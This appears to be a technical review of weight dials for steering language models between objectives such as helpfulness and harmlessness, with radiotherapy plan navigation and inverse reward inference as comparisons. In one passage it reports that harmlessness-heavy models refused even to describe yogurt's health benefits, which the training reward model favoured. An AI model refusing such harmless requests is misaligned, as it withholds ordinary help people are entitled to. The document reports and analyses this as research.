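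Lee and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, using a faithfulness score and a general-purpose quality score. MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at all eleven weight settings, so the whole range was effectively one dead zone. Even models trained separately at each setting differed only slightly. The researchers attribute this to the two scorers being nearly independent, since they agreed on which of two responses was better 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

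Near-independence alone does not explain the collapse. If those comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, 56% of the pairs have a switching weight. Suppose also that the two scores are independent and normally distributed with variance σ² across the reference model's responses. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy raises the first average by wσ²/β and the second by (1 − w)σ²/β, so changing w still changes both averages. The front becomes very short if σ²/β is small, meaning that the responses to each prompt have similar scores, or if some responses are close to the best on both objectives. Measuring the spread of scores within each prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

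### How the steering method shapes the sweep

A model trained separately at each weight is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the front. The method that Tsoi and Dönmez use, MODPO, does this without reinforcement learning. For each pair of responses, let m₁ be the more helpful response's lead in helpfulness and m₂ its lead on the second objective, which is negative if it trails. Let d be the amount by which training has increased the log-odds of the more helpful response over the other. If the labels follow the usual logistic model, the loss is smallest when

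β·d = w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂

So d is linear in w and changes sign at the pair's switching weight. Any other shape in a real model points to limited training, a limited model, or interference between prompts.

*Selecting the nearest model.* Training a model at every weight takes a lot of compute, so Tsoi and Dönmez tried serving each request with the trained model whose weight was closest. If models are trained at intervals of 0.2, starting from 0, every request between 0.1 and 0.3 gets the model trained at 0.2. These dead zones come from the spacing of the stored models and would exist even if the front were perfectly smooth.

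Rame and colleagues introduced merging models in 2023 to avoid training one at every weight, but later tests have been less favorable. Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging on a helpfulness and harmlessness task, combining the two models trained at the weights on either side of each requested weight. Merging and using the nearest trained model both helped cover new trade-offs, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the requested weight. The five test weights were halfway between trained weights, which is the hardest case for using the nearest model.

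Tan and colleagues merged two single-objective models with average helpfulness scores of −0.35 and 1.91. At equal weights, the merged model scored −0.68, lower than either. The shape of the front can't explain this, because raising the weight on an objective can't lower its score when the weighted sum is maximized exactly. Chance is also an unlikely cause, because with only 500 prompts the difference of 0.33 from the lower-scoring model would be about three standard errors. However, a separate language model that graded the answers placed the merged model between the other two, so the dip may be specific to the reward model.

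*Bone Soups*, a later variant, trains its starting models on skewed mixtures of the objectives before merging them. Lee and colleagues found that its front collapsed for some choices of skew, including the 0.6 that its inventors recommended, so the range of trade-offs available to the user depends on a setting the user never sees.

Suppose one model is 99% sure that it should answer a question and another is 99% sure that it should refuse. If the system mixes their output probabilities with the rule from Shi and colleagues, the log-odds of answering are 4.6(2w − 1), where w is the weight on the first model. The chance of answering rises from 10% to 90% over nearly half of the range of w. If both models are 99.99% sure, the same rise takes about a quarter of the range. If the first is 99.9% sure and the second only 90%, answering and refusing are equally likely at w = 0.24 instead of 0.5.

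When the models are trained with the same KL penalty, their confidence reflects the rewards, so these shifts may be correct. MATO instead runs one model several times, each time with a prompt naming a single preference, so the model's confidence reflects how strongly it follows that prompt.

MATO also changes the weights while it writes. It tracks a running total R for each preference, which measures how much better the text so far fits the prompt with that preference than the prompt without it. The weight at each token is then proportional to

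w_initial · exp(−R/τ)

where τ is 1 in the main experiments. A preference that is ahead loses weight, and one that is behind gains it. If the user asks for 0.8 and 0.2, a lead of 1.39 for the first preference makes the weights equal. A lead of 0.01 per token reaches that level after 139 tokens, about the length of an average answer in one of Luo and colleagues' tests. This feedback compresses the middle of the dial.

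It may also create a jump near the ends. A weight of exactly zero stays at zero, but a weight of 0.01 grows to 0.5 once the other preference is ahead by 4.6. A sweep in steps of 0.2 could not detect such a jump.

*Writing the weights in the prompt.* A developer can put the weights in the prompt and use them to decide which of two sampled responses the model should learn from. When Lee and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with one such method, MO-ODPO, the front stayed collapsed through four passes over the data. If one response in a sampled pair is better on both objectives, the training label is the same at every weight, so the model can't learn from that pair how its responses should change with the weights. The method's inventors got a spread-out front from a larger model, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how steerable the model already is.

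Sharing one model across all weights can also strengthen the KL penalty. With M objectives and evenly distributed weights, each objective influences the behavior shared across weights with an average weight of 1/M. Lee and colleagues prove that the same β then acts on this shared behavior M times as strongly as in a single-objective model. Dividing β by M seemed to improve their fronts, although they also relaxed a limit on how far the model could move.

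*Tolerating losses.* The training rule that Tan and colleagues use discounts losses, so it does not maximize a fixed weighted sum at every step. If a token raises the expected result on one of two objectives by 1 and lowers it by 1 on the other, their default setting counts only 24% of the loss. An ordinary weighted sum would encourage that token only if the objective that gains has more than half of the weight, but under their rule a weight of about 0.19 is enough. For weights between about 0.19 and 0.81, training encourages both this token and one with the opposite effects. They prove that the bias from discounting losses disappears as training settles, provided that these gains and losses shrink toward zero.

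### Which weights are hard

If one model has to serve every setting, some settings can get too little training. Lee and colleagues argue this by considering a change to the model that improves its score by Δ on 90% of the weights and worsens it by Δ on the other 10%. Training on the average score favors this change because it raises the average by 0.8Δ.

The way developers choose weights during training can therefore create dead zones. In the experiment where the humor front collapsed, Lee and colleagues drew weights from a distribution centered on 0.5. About 95% of draws fall between 0.21 and 0.79, and only about 0.2% fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the model was almost never trained on weights near 0 or 1. Drawing more weights near the ends restored the front, but worked less well than the centered distribution for harmlessness and helpfulness.

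MAESTRO moves its training toward weights where the current model scores worst. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted score in the sweep was 0.76. The lowest score was 0.41 for Bone Soups, the best competing method in that comparison, and 0.29 for ordinary merging.

A setting can have a low weighted score even when more training would not help, because the best possible score is often lowest in the middle of the weight range. For the five policies, a perfect system scores 10 at both ends and 6 at w = 0.5. MAESTRO's training rule would still move toward the middle, although nothing remained to improve. Regret would be a better guide, but measuring it requires separately trained models.

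The gap between the best-served and worst-served weights has a similar problem. On the usual grid, the perfect system has a gap of 4, while a system that returns E at every setting has a gap of 1. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get a small gap by ignoring the weights, and they advise reading the gap alongside the lowest score.

### What happens to single answers

In one example, Lee and colleagues asked MAESTRO at three weight settings which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. The answer at equal weights falls between the other two, but the example has no setting between equal weights and full weight on harmlessness, so the change from answering to refusing could be gradual or sudden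 in that range.

A curve can also depend heavily on the scorer, as refusals show. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused even to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training favored these refusals, while a second one penalized them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models not used in training, the harmlessness-heavy half of every front got worse on both objectives.

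Tan and colleagues give one model answer at each of their six weights to a question about whether flight attendants need special training. The answers contain 24, 22, 35, 100, 79 and 11 words, although the paper describes them as growing steadily more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rises. The last answer, at 0.9, says that the model doesn't understand the question. Their harmlessness-only model gives a similar answer to another question, so the weights in this example may be on harmlessness instead, but even then the lengths would not change steadily.

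The example gives only one answer per weight, sampled at temperature 1. Answers from a single weight might vary enough in length to explain both apparent jumps, the rise from 35 to 100 words between weights 0.5 and 0.6 and the fall from 79 to 11.

In Luo and colleagues' example, a user asks for a story about nuclear physics. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, MATO tells a story that explains the strong nuclear force. With 0.7 on humor, it tells one about a scientist who tries to get energy from breakfast cereal. These are different kinds of story, and we can't tell from two settings whether a story halfway between them exists.

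Tan and colleagues also plot the full distribution of scores across prompts. The distributions move steadily as the weights change, which they take as evidence of fine control. However, the distributions can also move this way when individual prompts switch abruptly from one behavior to the other. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. At equal weights, the standard deviation across prompts was 1.90 for helpfulness and 1.54 for harmlessness, so the centers would have to be roughly 3 to 4 points apart. The average scores of the two single-objective models differ by about 2.3 points, so the distribution would probably still have one peak even if half of the prompts had switched completely.

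### Smooth fronts or hidden switches

This evidence could mean that language models have fronts smooth enough for ordinary weights. The evenly spaced points from separately trained models and the smoothing effect of the KL penalty support this. Alternatively, individual prompts may switch abruptly, and coarse grids and averages over hundreds of prompts may hide the switches. The example answers are consistent with this second explanation but too few to establish it.

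A rough calculation suggests how abrupt a typical switch would be. On the reward models that Lee and colleagues and Tan and colleagues share, Tan's two single-objective models differ by 2.26 points on helpfulness and 2.35 on harmlessness. Suppose that the two main candidate responses to a prompt differ by the same amounts. The chance of the second response then rises from 10% to 90% over a range of

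2 ln 9 · β / (2.26 + 2.35) ≈ 0.95β

Lee and colleagues list a penalty strength of 0.2, which gives a range of about 0.19. Tan and colleagues start from 0.05, which gives about 0.05. The response to a single prompt would therefore change over half a step to two steps of a 0.1 grid. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because both groups adjust the penalty during training and stop after one pass through the data.

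The way a model picks its words also affects how its answers change with the weight. Tsoi and Dönmez use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token. As probabilities change gradually, the text stays the same until a different token becomes the most likely, and then everything after that token can change too. The penalty's smoothing is therefore lost in individual answers, but it can remain in the average over prompts because they switch at different weights. With random sampling, the mixture of answers changes instead.

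The two readings can both be true, since one concerns averages and the other single answers. For helpfulness and humor, the averages suggest that trained models have smooth fronts, so a developer who wants a certain average level of humor can probably set it with a linear weight. Someone adjusting the weight for one question has much less reason to expect a gradual response.

### A decisive test

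A test that could settle the matter would use steps of about 0.01 and keep the prompts separate. For a few hundred fixed prompts, it would record:

- about 20 sampled answers per prompt at each weight, along with the greedy answer
- each answer's score on every objective, from the reward models used in training and from others
- its length, any repetition, and whether it is a refusal
- the probability that the model gives, at each weight, to the same fixed answer and the same fixed refusal

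The last measurement involves no sampling noise and has a clear prediction. Let the answer gain Δx on helpfulness over the refusal and lose Δy on harmlessness. For a system that maximizes the weighted sum with a KL penalty,

ln(p_answer / p_refusal) = ln(q_answer / q_refusal) + (w(Δx + Δy) − Δy) / β

where p is the model's probability and q the reference model's. Plotted against w, this is a straight line. A steep line means an abrupt switch that the objectives themselves cause. A curve with flat stretches and steps means that the steering method is responsible. If the reference model also sees the weights in its prompt, as it does in MAESTRO, its own log-odds have to be subtracted first.

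Researchers could also estimate the switching weights before training by sampling perhaps 100 responses to each prompt from the reference model, scoring them, and calculating which are corners. The spread of these weights would predict the average curve, although training may produce responses that the reference model almost never gives.

Sweeps with separately trained models are coarse because each weight requires its own training run. Lee and colleagues used 102 GPU hours for eleven models, so 101 models would take roughly 940. MAESTRO took 9 hours in total, and testing it at more weights requires only generating more text. A practical plan would be to sweep MAESTRO's single model finely, find the intervals where many prompts switch, and train separate models only in those intervals, with several training runs at each weight.

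## People tuning weights by hand

A person using the five-policy assistant sees a dial and answers, but not a table of scores. If C's answers are too long and turning the dial down from 0.8 to 0.6 does not change them, the user may conclude that the dial is broken, or that thoroughness and brevity do not conflict and C is the best policy.

Trying two more settings, 0.01 and 0.99, would rule out both ideas. If the objectives did not conflict, one policy would be best at every weight, and the user would get the same answer at both ends of the dial. But the user gets A at 0.01 and C at 0.99, so the dial works, the objectives conflict, and the answer switches at least once in between.

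Between 0.6 and 0.5, thoroughness drops from 10 to 4, and a user who wants something in the middle will try the settings in between. The system returns B at 0.55, C at 0.575, B at 0.5625 and 0.56875, and C at 0.571875. After these five tries, the user has located the switch between B and C to within about 0.003 but has seen no new answers. No setting yields E, however fine the steps. Alfaris also warns in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a lecture for engineers, that smaller steps do not recover the points that a weighted sum misses where the front dents inward.

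Random sampling can make the assistant word its answers differently each time, so a user who changes a weight between two answers may mistake a chance difference for an effect of the weight. Repeating a question several times at one setting guards against this.

### Radiotherapy by trial and error

Radiotherapy planners have tuned weights by hand for decades. Beams that reach a tumor also pass through healthy organs, so every treatment plan balances the dose to the tumor against the dose to those organs. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, software divides each beam into beamlets and sets the strength of each one. According to *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013), around 10,000 beamlet strengths determine the dose in around a million small cubes of tissue.

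No planner could choose 10,000 numbers directly, so the planner sets objectives, weights and limits, runs the optimizer, looks at the resulting doses and adjusts the settings. In difficult cases the physician then asks for changes and the planner starts again, until they have an acceptable plan or run out of time. Craft says this process is inefficient and often leads to suboptimal plans. Tuning is hard partly because many objectives, such as the sum of squared deviations from the prescribed dose, have no clear clinical meaning, which makes it difficult to predict how a weight will affect a patient.

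Software can calculate how a small change in a limit would affect the result, but Craft considers this of limited use because the calculation holds only for small changes. The five-policy dial is an extreme case. At 0.8, the calculation correctly shows that a small change in the weight has no effect, but it doesn't show that the policy switches at 4/7.

Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, write that subtle changes in one parameter can have profound effects on the dose distribution. They did not measure how doses responded to weights, so these effects may or may not be jumps. The basic problem is convex when its objectives and limits are, which is a reason to expect fairly smooth fronts. Jumps become more likely when hardware restricts the choice of plans. If a plan may use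 only seven beams from a grid of 36 angles, there are about 8.3 million possible sets, and Craft describes the front as a patchwork whose patches use different angles. The bracket designs had a similar structure, with a separate local front for each layout.

Slow planning is weak evidence of dead zones, because long computations, trade-offs among a dozen organs and a physician's unstated preferences would make trial and error slow even on a perfectly smooth front.

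### Moving among stored plans

Later systems compute a set of plans in advance and let the user move among them. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) describes one that optimizes various weighted sums, producing between n + 1 and about 4n plans for n objectives. Each objective has a slider, and moving a slider blends the stored plans and updates the doses on screen in real time. In the system tested in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025), each slider also shows the range of doses still achievable, which changes as the user moves the other sliders. The user can lock in a limit that later moves cannot violate.

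Blending works because doses add up. Let x₁ and x₂ be the beamlet strengths of two plans, and let D be the matrix that converts strengths to doses. Then

D(½x₁ + ½x₂) = ½Dx₁ + ½Dx₂

so every part of the body receives the average of its two doses. If the measure of harm to an organ is a convex function of dose, the blended plan's harm is no greater than the average of the two. An even mixture of B and C gives each reader one extreme or the other, but a blended plan gives the patient a real compromise. The slider can also stop partway along a flat segment, where a weight would leave a tie. One physician in Müller and colleagues' study, asked to choose between two plans for a brain tumor, would have preferred the average of the two.

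The machine may not be able to deliver the blend exactly. Averaging two plans with five beams each can produce a plan with ten, and the software has to convert the result into a plan the machine can deliver quickly. In Howard and colleagues' tests, this conversion changed average doses by at most 0.7 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) and maximum doses by at most 1.8 Gy. Kierkels and colleagues found that the conversion reduced plan quality in some cases.

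### What the clinical comparisons found

Three studies compared this kind of navigation with conventional planning: *Improved planning time and plan quality through multicriteria optimization for intensity-modulated radiotherapy* (Craft, Hong and colleagues, 2011), a study by Kierkels and colleagues, and *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2024).

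| Study | Patients | Navigation | Conventional | Quality of the navigated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft and colleagues | 10, brain or pancreas | 12 min | 135 min | Physicians preferred them in all 10 blind comparisons |
| Kierkels and colleagues | 20, head and neck | 43 min | About 205 min | Similar blind ratings, but preferred in only 40% of cases |
| He and colleagues | 30, stomach | 37 min | 91 min | Lower doses to most organs, less even dose to the target |

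The savings are large, but the three groups counted time differently. In the first study, the time physicians spent rose from 4.8 to 8.6 minutes per patient. The times reported by He and colleagues exclude the computer's time for generating the stored plans and the physicians' time for reviewing them. Kierkels and colleagues estimated the 205 minutes from their department's usual workflow instead of timing the plans.

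The last of these comparisons was a hard test for navigation, because three novices made the navigated plans and planners with at least five years' experience made the others. The novices reduced the average dose to the parotid (salivary) gland farther from the tumor from 28.1 to 23.0 Gy, which lowered the estimated risk of a dry mouth by 8.4 percentage points. But some of their plans gave too little dose to the target near these glands, and correcting that would reduce the gain. The dose to the swallowing muscles rose slightly. It had no slider, and users can trade off only the quantities that the developers have scored.

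In the study by He and colleagues, a different planner used each method, so differences between the planners could explain some of the results. Navigation reduced the share of the left kidney receiving at least 15 Gy from 36% to 27%. The median dose to the most exposed 2% of the small intestine was 3.43 Gy lower with navigation, but the median reduction for individual patients was only 0.54 Gy.

Howard and colleagues started from ten existing plans that planners had made using software trained on earlier patients. Navigation reduced the average dose to the throat muscles by 2.0 to 3.4 Gy, but it made the target doses less even and less closely shaped to the targets. In three patients, coverage of the low-dose target fell slightly below its goal. When they generated the stored plans ten times from identical inputs, the set varied, so the range a slider covers can depend on the run.

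All these studies compared plans and didn't measure patients' later health. They also can't show how much time users saved by avoiding dead zones, because navigation also moves the slow computation to an earlier stage and gives immediate feedback, as well as replacing weights with positions among plans. To separate these effects, researchers could give two groups the same stored plans and the same instant display, but give one group a weight dial and the other blending sliders.

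People who can move freely among plans may also stop at one they will not prefer later. In Müller and colleagues' study, dosimetrists (planning specialists) and the treating physicians each produced a set of plans by navigation. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the plans without knowing which were theirs. They preferred their own in five of 22 cases and the dosimetrist's in 12, with no preference in the other five. The difference was not statistically significant, and a second physician who judged the ten prostate cases leaned the other way, but the result does not support the idea that a tuned plan records a stable preference. With practice on the sliders, the average time for prostate cases fell from 13 minutes in the first five to 7 in the last five. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that results vary appreciably with the physician's experience.

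Some clinics prefer less freedom. Craft reports the objection that fixed planning standards promote quality and reproducibility, but replies that patients' anatomy and medical histories differ too much for one standard to suit everyone. Planning can also be automated. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* describes software that carries out the whole process, including choosing among stored plans, with results no worse than manual planning in a small sample. But *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* notes that developers still calibrate two of the three main kinds of automated planning mostly by trial and error. They do this tuning once for a whole group of patients, whereas planners used to repeat it for each patient.

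### Studies of sliders

No published user study appears to measure dead zones in a weight slider, whether for robots, recommender systems or language models. The closest studies cover parts of the problem.

*GANSlider* (2022) tested sliders that control an image generator. With more sliders, people felt less confident, reported a higher workload, and found it harder to decide which slider to move next and how far. Sliders with a strip of preview images received slightly better ratings. These sliders did not set weights on objectives, but previews would be useful on a weight dial too. A strip above the five-policy dial, in steps of 0.1, would show four copies of A, two of B and five of C, so a user would see the dead zones before moving the dial.

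In robotics, *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) derived weights from people's answers to questions about their priorities. Its online study tested whether people preferred the resulting robot behavior to arbitrary behavior, and whether they preferred controllers that leave several actions open. Participants did not adjust the weights themselves, so the study could not record a range where changing them had no effect.

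Two other designs avoid asking for weights. *User preference extraction using dynamic query sliders in conjunction with UPS-EMO algorithm* (2011) gives each objective a slider for its acceptable range and highlights the solutions that qualify. A minimum of 5 for both thoroughness and brevity leaves only E. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) proposes a screen layout and lets the user move its elements. It then infers priorities from how much each objective's value changes, counting recent edits more. This assumes that people change what they care about most, which could fail if one small move affects several objectives.

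A direct study of dead zones would be simple to run. Researchers could log every slider movement, count how many left the behavior unchanged, and ask participants what they believed the slider did. Half of the participants would use an ordinary slider, and the other half would use one marked with the weights at which the behavior switches.

### Stability intervals and acceptability

Decision analysts have two tools that show dead zones. A *weight stability interval* is the range over which one objective's weight can vary, with the other weights kept in proportion, without changing which option is best. With two objectives, it is the option's weight cell. At a setting of 0.75, C's interval runs from 4/7 to 1, so the user can see that turning the dial to 0.65 will not change the chosen option.

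With three objectives, each weight has its own interval. Take A, B and C with the friendliness scores from earlier (8, 5 and 8), and weights of 0.4 on thoroughness, 0.4 on brevity and 0.2 on friendliness. B is the best policy here, and it stays the best while

- the weight on thoroughness is between 0.368 and 0.419
- the weight on brevity is between 0.385 and 0.455
- the weight on friendliness is below 0.25

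These intervals hold only when one weight changes at a time. Weights of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.24 each lie inside their interval, but together they select A, with a weighted sum of 5.82 against 5.80 for B. An interface that displayed the three intervals side by side could therefore falsely reassure users.

The *acceptability index* avoids this problem by considering all the weights together. It is the share of weight space in which an option ranks first. Analysts usually estimate it by drawing many random sets of weights and counting how often each option ranks first, a method called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. They can also count how often an option comes second. For the five policies, these shares can be calculated exactly from the switching weights and the other ties.

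| Policy | Ranks first | Ranks second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 12% |
| B | 24% | 33% |
| C | 43% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 50% |
| E | 0% | 5% |

The second column shows that D, which a sweep never finds, is the runner-up at every weight above 0.5, apart from the tie at 4/7. C, by contrast, is either first or no better than third. A developer who saw only the first column might delete D, although it is a sensible second suggestion for anyone who finds C too long.

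The index depends on which weights the analyst considers plausible. If users' weights are uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6, B's share rises to 86%, C's falls to 14% and A's falls to zero. The index also depends on the units of the scores, so a high value does not indicate quality.

Analysts can draw the scores at random as well, which helps when measurements are noisy. Suppose E's brevity is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6. E then ranks first in about 1.6% of draws, all with a brevity above 5.33. An index that is small but not zero would be a reason to measure E again before ruling it out.

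### Repairing the dial

A developer can respace the dial by marking it in distance along the front and having the system look up the weight for each position, as SURF does. On a smooth front, such as the nearly flat one, this gives the user an even response. On the five policies, every position between B and C would correspond to the weight 4/7, so the tie-breaking rule would determine which policy the user gets there.

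The system could replace the dial with a menu of A, B and C, giving a sample answer and a weight range for each. It could describe the ranges as exchange rates. For example, C suits someone who would give up more than 4/3 points of brevity for a point of thoroughness. The menu could also include D and E, marked as policies that no weight selects on its own. Users could then see all the options, but a menu works only when there are few distinct behaviors. The imaginary assistant with 1,000 prompts had 1,001 corners, most of them nearly identical, and someone would have to decide which few to show.

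*Randomizing between neighbors* fills the gap on average. If the system answers like C with probability p and like B otherwise, the average thoroughness is 4 + 6p, so a dial for p would change the average evenly. But each answer is still like B or C, and two people with the same setting can get different ones. Radiotherapy avoids this problem only because doses physically combine.

A stronger KL penalty also replaces the jump with a gradual shift in probabilities, and it can produce policies that the weighted sum would never choose. With β = 1, equal reference probabilities and a weight of 4/7, the assistant would answer like B, C or D 24% of the time each, like E 21% of the time and like A 6% of the time. The user would sometimes get E but couldn't select it, and would see all five behaviors at one setting. The penalty is usually applied during training, so a user can't adjust it later.

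**Replacing the weighted sum.** Two methods from radiotherapy reach E directly. In *prioritized optimization*, the user ranks the objectives and the system optimizes them in that order. In Craft's example, the first step maximizes the chance of controlling the tumor while keeping the spinal cord below 45 Gy, and achieves 98%. The second step minimizes the dose to the lungs while keeping the chance of control at 97% or more. A user of the assistant could similarly require a thoroughness of at least 6 and then ask for the greatest brevity, which selects E. *Goal programming* minimizes the total shortfall from a set of targets. With targets of 5 and 5, E has no shortfall, B and D fall short by 1, and A and C fall short by 5.

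Both methods return one answer per request, offer no natural way to explore the alternatives, and require the user to know which targets are realistic. Engineers who want a range of designs can instead use *normal boundary intersection*, Das and Dennis's weight-free method, which searches outward from a line between the ends of the front, much as the Pascoletti–Serafini method does. Another option, the *adaptive weighted sum*, begins with an ordinary sweep, finds the longest gaps, and repeats the sweep inside each one with limits that exclude the gap's two end points. Between B and C, these limits would leave only D and E, and the second sweep would select E below w = 0.5 and D above it.

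Alfaris compares the two methods with an ordinary weighted sum on two test problems, and measures unevenness as the variance of the gap lengths, multiplied by 10,000. The ranges for the dented front come from four sets of starting points.

| | Weighted sum | Normal boundary intersection | Adaptive weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex front: unevenness | 266 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Convex front: seconds | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
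| Dented front: unevenness | 632 | 3.6 to 11 | 4.3 |
| Dented front: seconds | 0.4 | 18 to 166 | 28 to 289 |
| Dented front: dominated points | 0 | 1 in each run | 0 |

Both replacements spaced their points far more evenly, but on the dented front they took at least 40 times as long. Normal boundary intersection also returned one dominated design in every run, so its users need to filter out such points.

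### The case for linear weights

Exact optimization of a weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated policy, but several of the replacements can. Under goal programming with targets of 5 and 5, policies scoring (6, 5) and (8, 7) tie because both meet the targets, so the dominated one can be selected. The ordinary Chebyshev rule has the same problem. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, it rates (5, 7) and (5, 9) the same because it counts only the larger shortfall.

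Linear weights are also simple. They combine several objectives into one, so developers can use any ordinary training method or optimizer, and each setting defines an exchange rate between the objectives. The selected behavior jumps only where the weighted scores tie, so landing on the wrong side of a switch lowers the weighted score very little.

If a weight represents how much brevity a user would trade for thoroughness, a dead zone is not a fault. Someone who would give up 2 points of brevity for a point of thoroughness (a weight of 2/3) and someone who would give up 9 (a weight of 0.9) are both right to choose C, and a dial that gave them different answers would give at least one of them a worse answer. The problem is that the dial looks like a volume control, so users expect every turn to change the answer. Marking 1/3 and 4/7 on the dial, with a sample answer for each range, would correct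 that expectation without changing the policy or the rule. A user who wants E would still need a different rule, but could see that the dial doesn't offer it.

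## What an accepted behavior says about a user's weights

Marked switching weights show users where a dial changes the answer. An observer can also use them to infer a user's weights from a choice. Suppose a user judges answers by the weighted sum and can see all five policies. If B is this user's best option, w is between 1/3 and 4/7, and if C is, w is between 4/7 and 1. Seeing the user make the same choice again doesn't narrow the range, because the user would make that choice at any weight in it.

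If a user prefers no other behavior to D, their weight must be exactly 4/7. At that weight, B and C are just as good as D, so no weight fits a user who prefers D to both. No weight fits a user whose favorite is E, either.

### Many rewards for one behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which is usually large. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward.

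*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two reasons for this. "Representational" ambiguity is unavoidable. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behavior optimal, so no observation can rule it out. "Experimental" ambiguity comes from watching the person in too few situations, and in one of the two settings the paper studies, a small number of environments removes it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

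A weighted sum of known scores avoids the constant reward, and making the weights add up to 1 fixes the scale, leaving one unknown number. The dead zones are the experimental kind of ambiguity, because the user may have a definite weight that we can't determine from these five policies.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that ambiguity is harmless if all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome. The range from 4/7 to 1 is as good as an exact weight for choosing among the same five policies again, but it may not be for a new task. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that recent research has moved toward learning the whole set of rewards that explain a behavior,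 but that there is generally no consensus on how to pick one from it.

### Users who accept less than the best

People often accept an answer that is good enough. Suppose a user accepts any policy whose weighted sum is within 0.5 of the best.

| Accepted policy | Weights if it is the best | Weights if it is within 0.5 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.333 | 0 to 0.417 |
| B | 0.333 to 0.571 | 0.25 to 0.607 |
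| C | 0.571 to 1 | 0.536 to 1 |
| D | 0.571 only | 0.5 to 0.643 |
| E | none | 0.5 to 0.611 |

Each entry in the last column is a single interval because, as Botros and colleagues showed, the regret of a fixed behavior is a convex function of the weight, and a convex function can't dip below 0.5 in two separate places.

For neighboring corners, a tolerance of ε moves the edge of the interval by ε/(Δx + Δy). With ε = 0.5, B's lower edge, at the smaller jump, moves by 0.5/6, or 0.083, and its upper edge, at the larger jump, moves by 0.5/14, or 0.036. A large jump therefore limits the weight more reliably than a small one. The intervals now overlap, and a user with a weight of 0.55 would accept any policy except A.

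E fits some weight only if the tolerance is at least 1/7, and at exactly 1/7 it fits only the weight 4/7. *Approximate inverse optimization* uses this idea to handle imperfect choices. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) describes such methods as looking for the parameters that make the observed solution as close to optimal as possible. Applied to the five policies, such a method would assign a weight of 4/7 to a user who picked E, the same as for a user who picked D. If a developer then set the dial to 4/7 for the user who picked E, that user would get B, C or D, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

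Several imperfect choices can still narrow the range. If the same user accepts B on one day and E on another, with a tolerance of 0.5 both times, the weight must lie where the two intervals overlap, between 0.5 and 0.607. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) establishes a similar property, which it calls monotonic shrinkage, for sets of rewards inferred from several suboptimal demonstrations.

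However, the observer has to guess the tolerance. An observer who assumes 0.1 will conclude that nobody could accept E, while one who assumes 2 will learn from a choice of B only that the weight is below 0.714.

### What the user could choose from

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A choice shows only that the person preferred one option to the others they actually considered.

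On the five-policy dial, users see only A, B and C, apart from a possible tie at 4/7. Accepting B there can't show that B is better than E. It also can't show that the user judges answers by a weighted sum. At least three kinds of user would accept B:

- one who uses the weighted sum with a weight of 0.5
- one who judges an answer by its lower score, which is 4 for B and 0 for A and C
- one who wants the briefest answer with a thoroughness of at least 3

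Adding E to the menu would change only the second user's choice, since E's lower score is 5.

Each of A, B and C has its own weight cell, so some weight explains whichever one a user accepts. The user's choice is therefore no evidence for linear utility. Asking users to rank all three is only a slightly better test. No weight ranks B last, so a user who does so can't have linear utility. But the user who judges by the lower score puts B first and A and C equal, just as a user with a weight of 0.5 would.

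Offering B and E side by side is a much better test. A user who accepts B over A and C because of a weighted sum has a weight of at most 4/7, and B beats E at every weight below 3/5. If this user picks E, either the weighted sum is the wrong model or the user made a mistake. Such tests are worthwhile because linear weights are used throughout the field despite their limitations, according to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026).

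Mistakes about the menu can also make a consistent user look inconsistent. Without B, E is the best policy for weights from 5/11 to 1/2. Suppose a user with a weight of 0.47 picks E from a menu that leaves B out. An observer who wrongly thinks B was available will either find that no weight fits this choice, or allow a tolerance of 0.5 and infer a weight between 0.5 and 0.611, a range that excludes the true weight.

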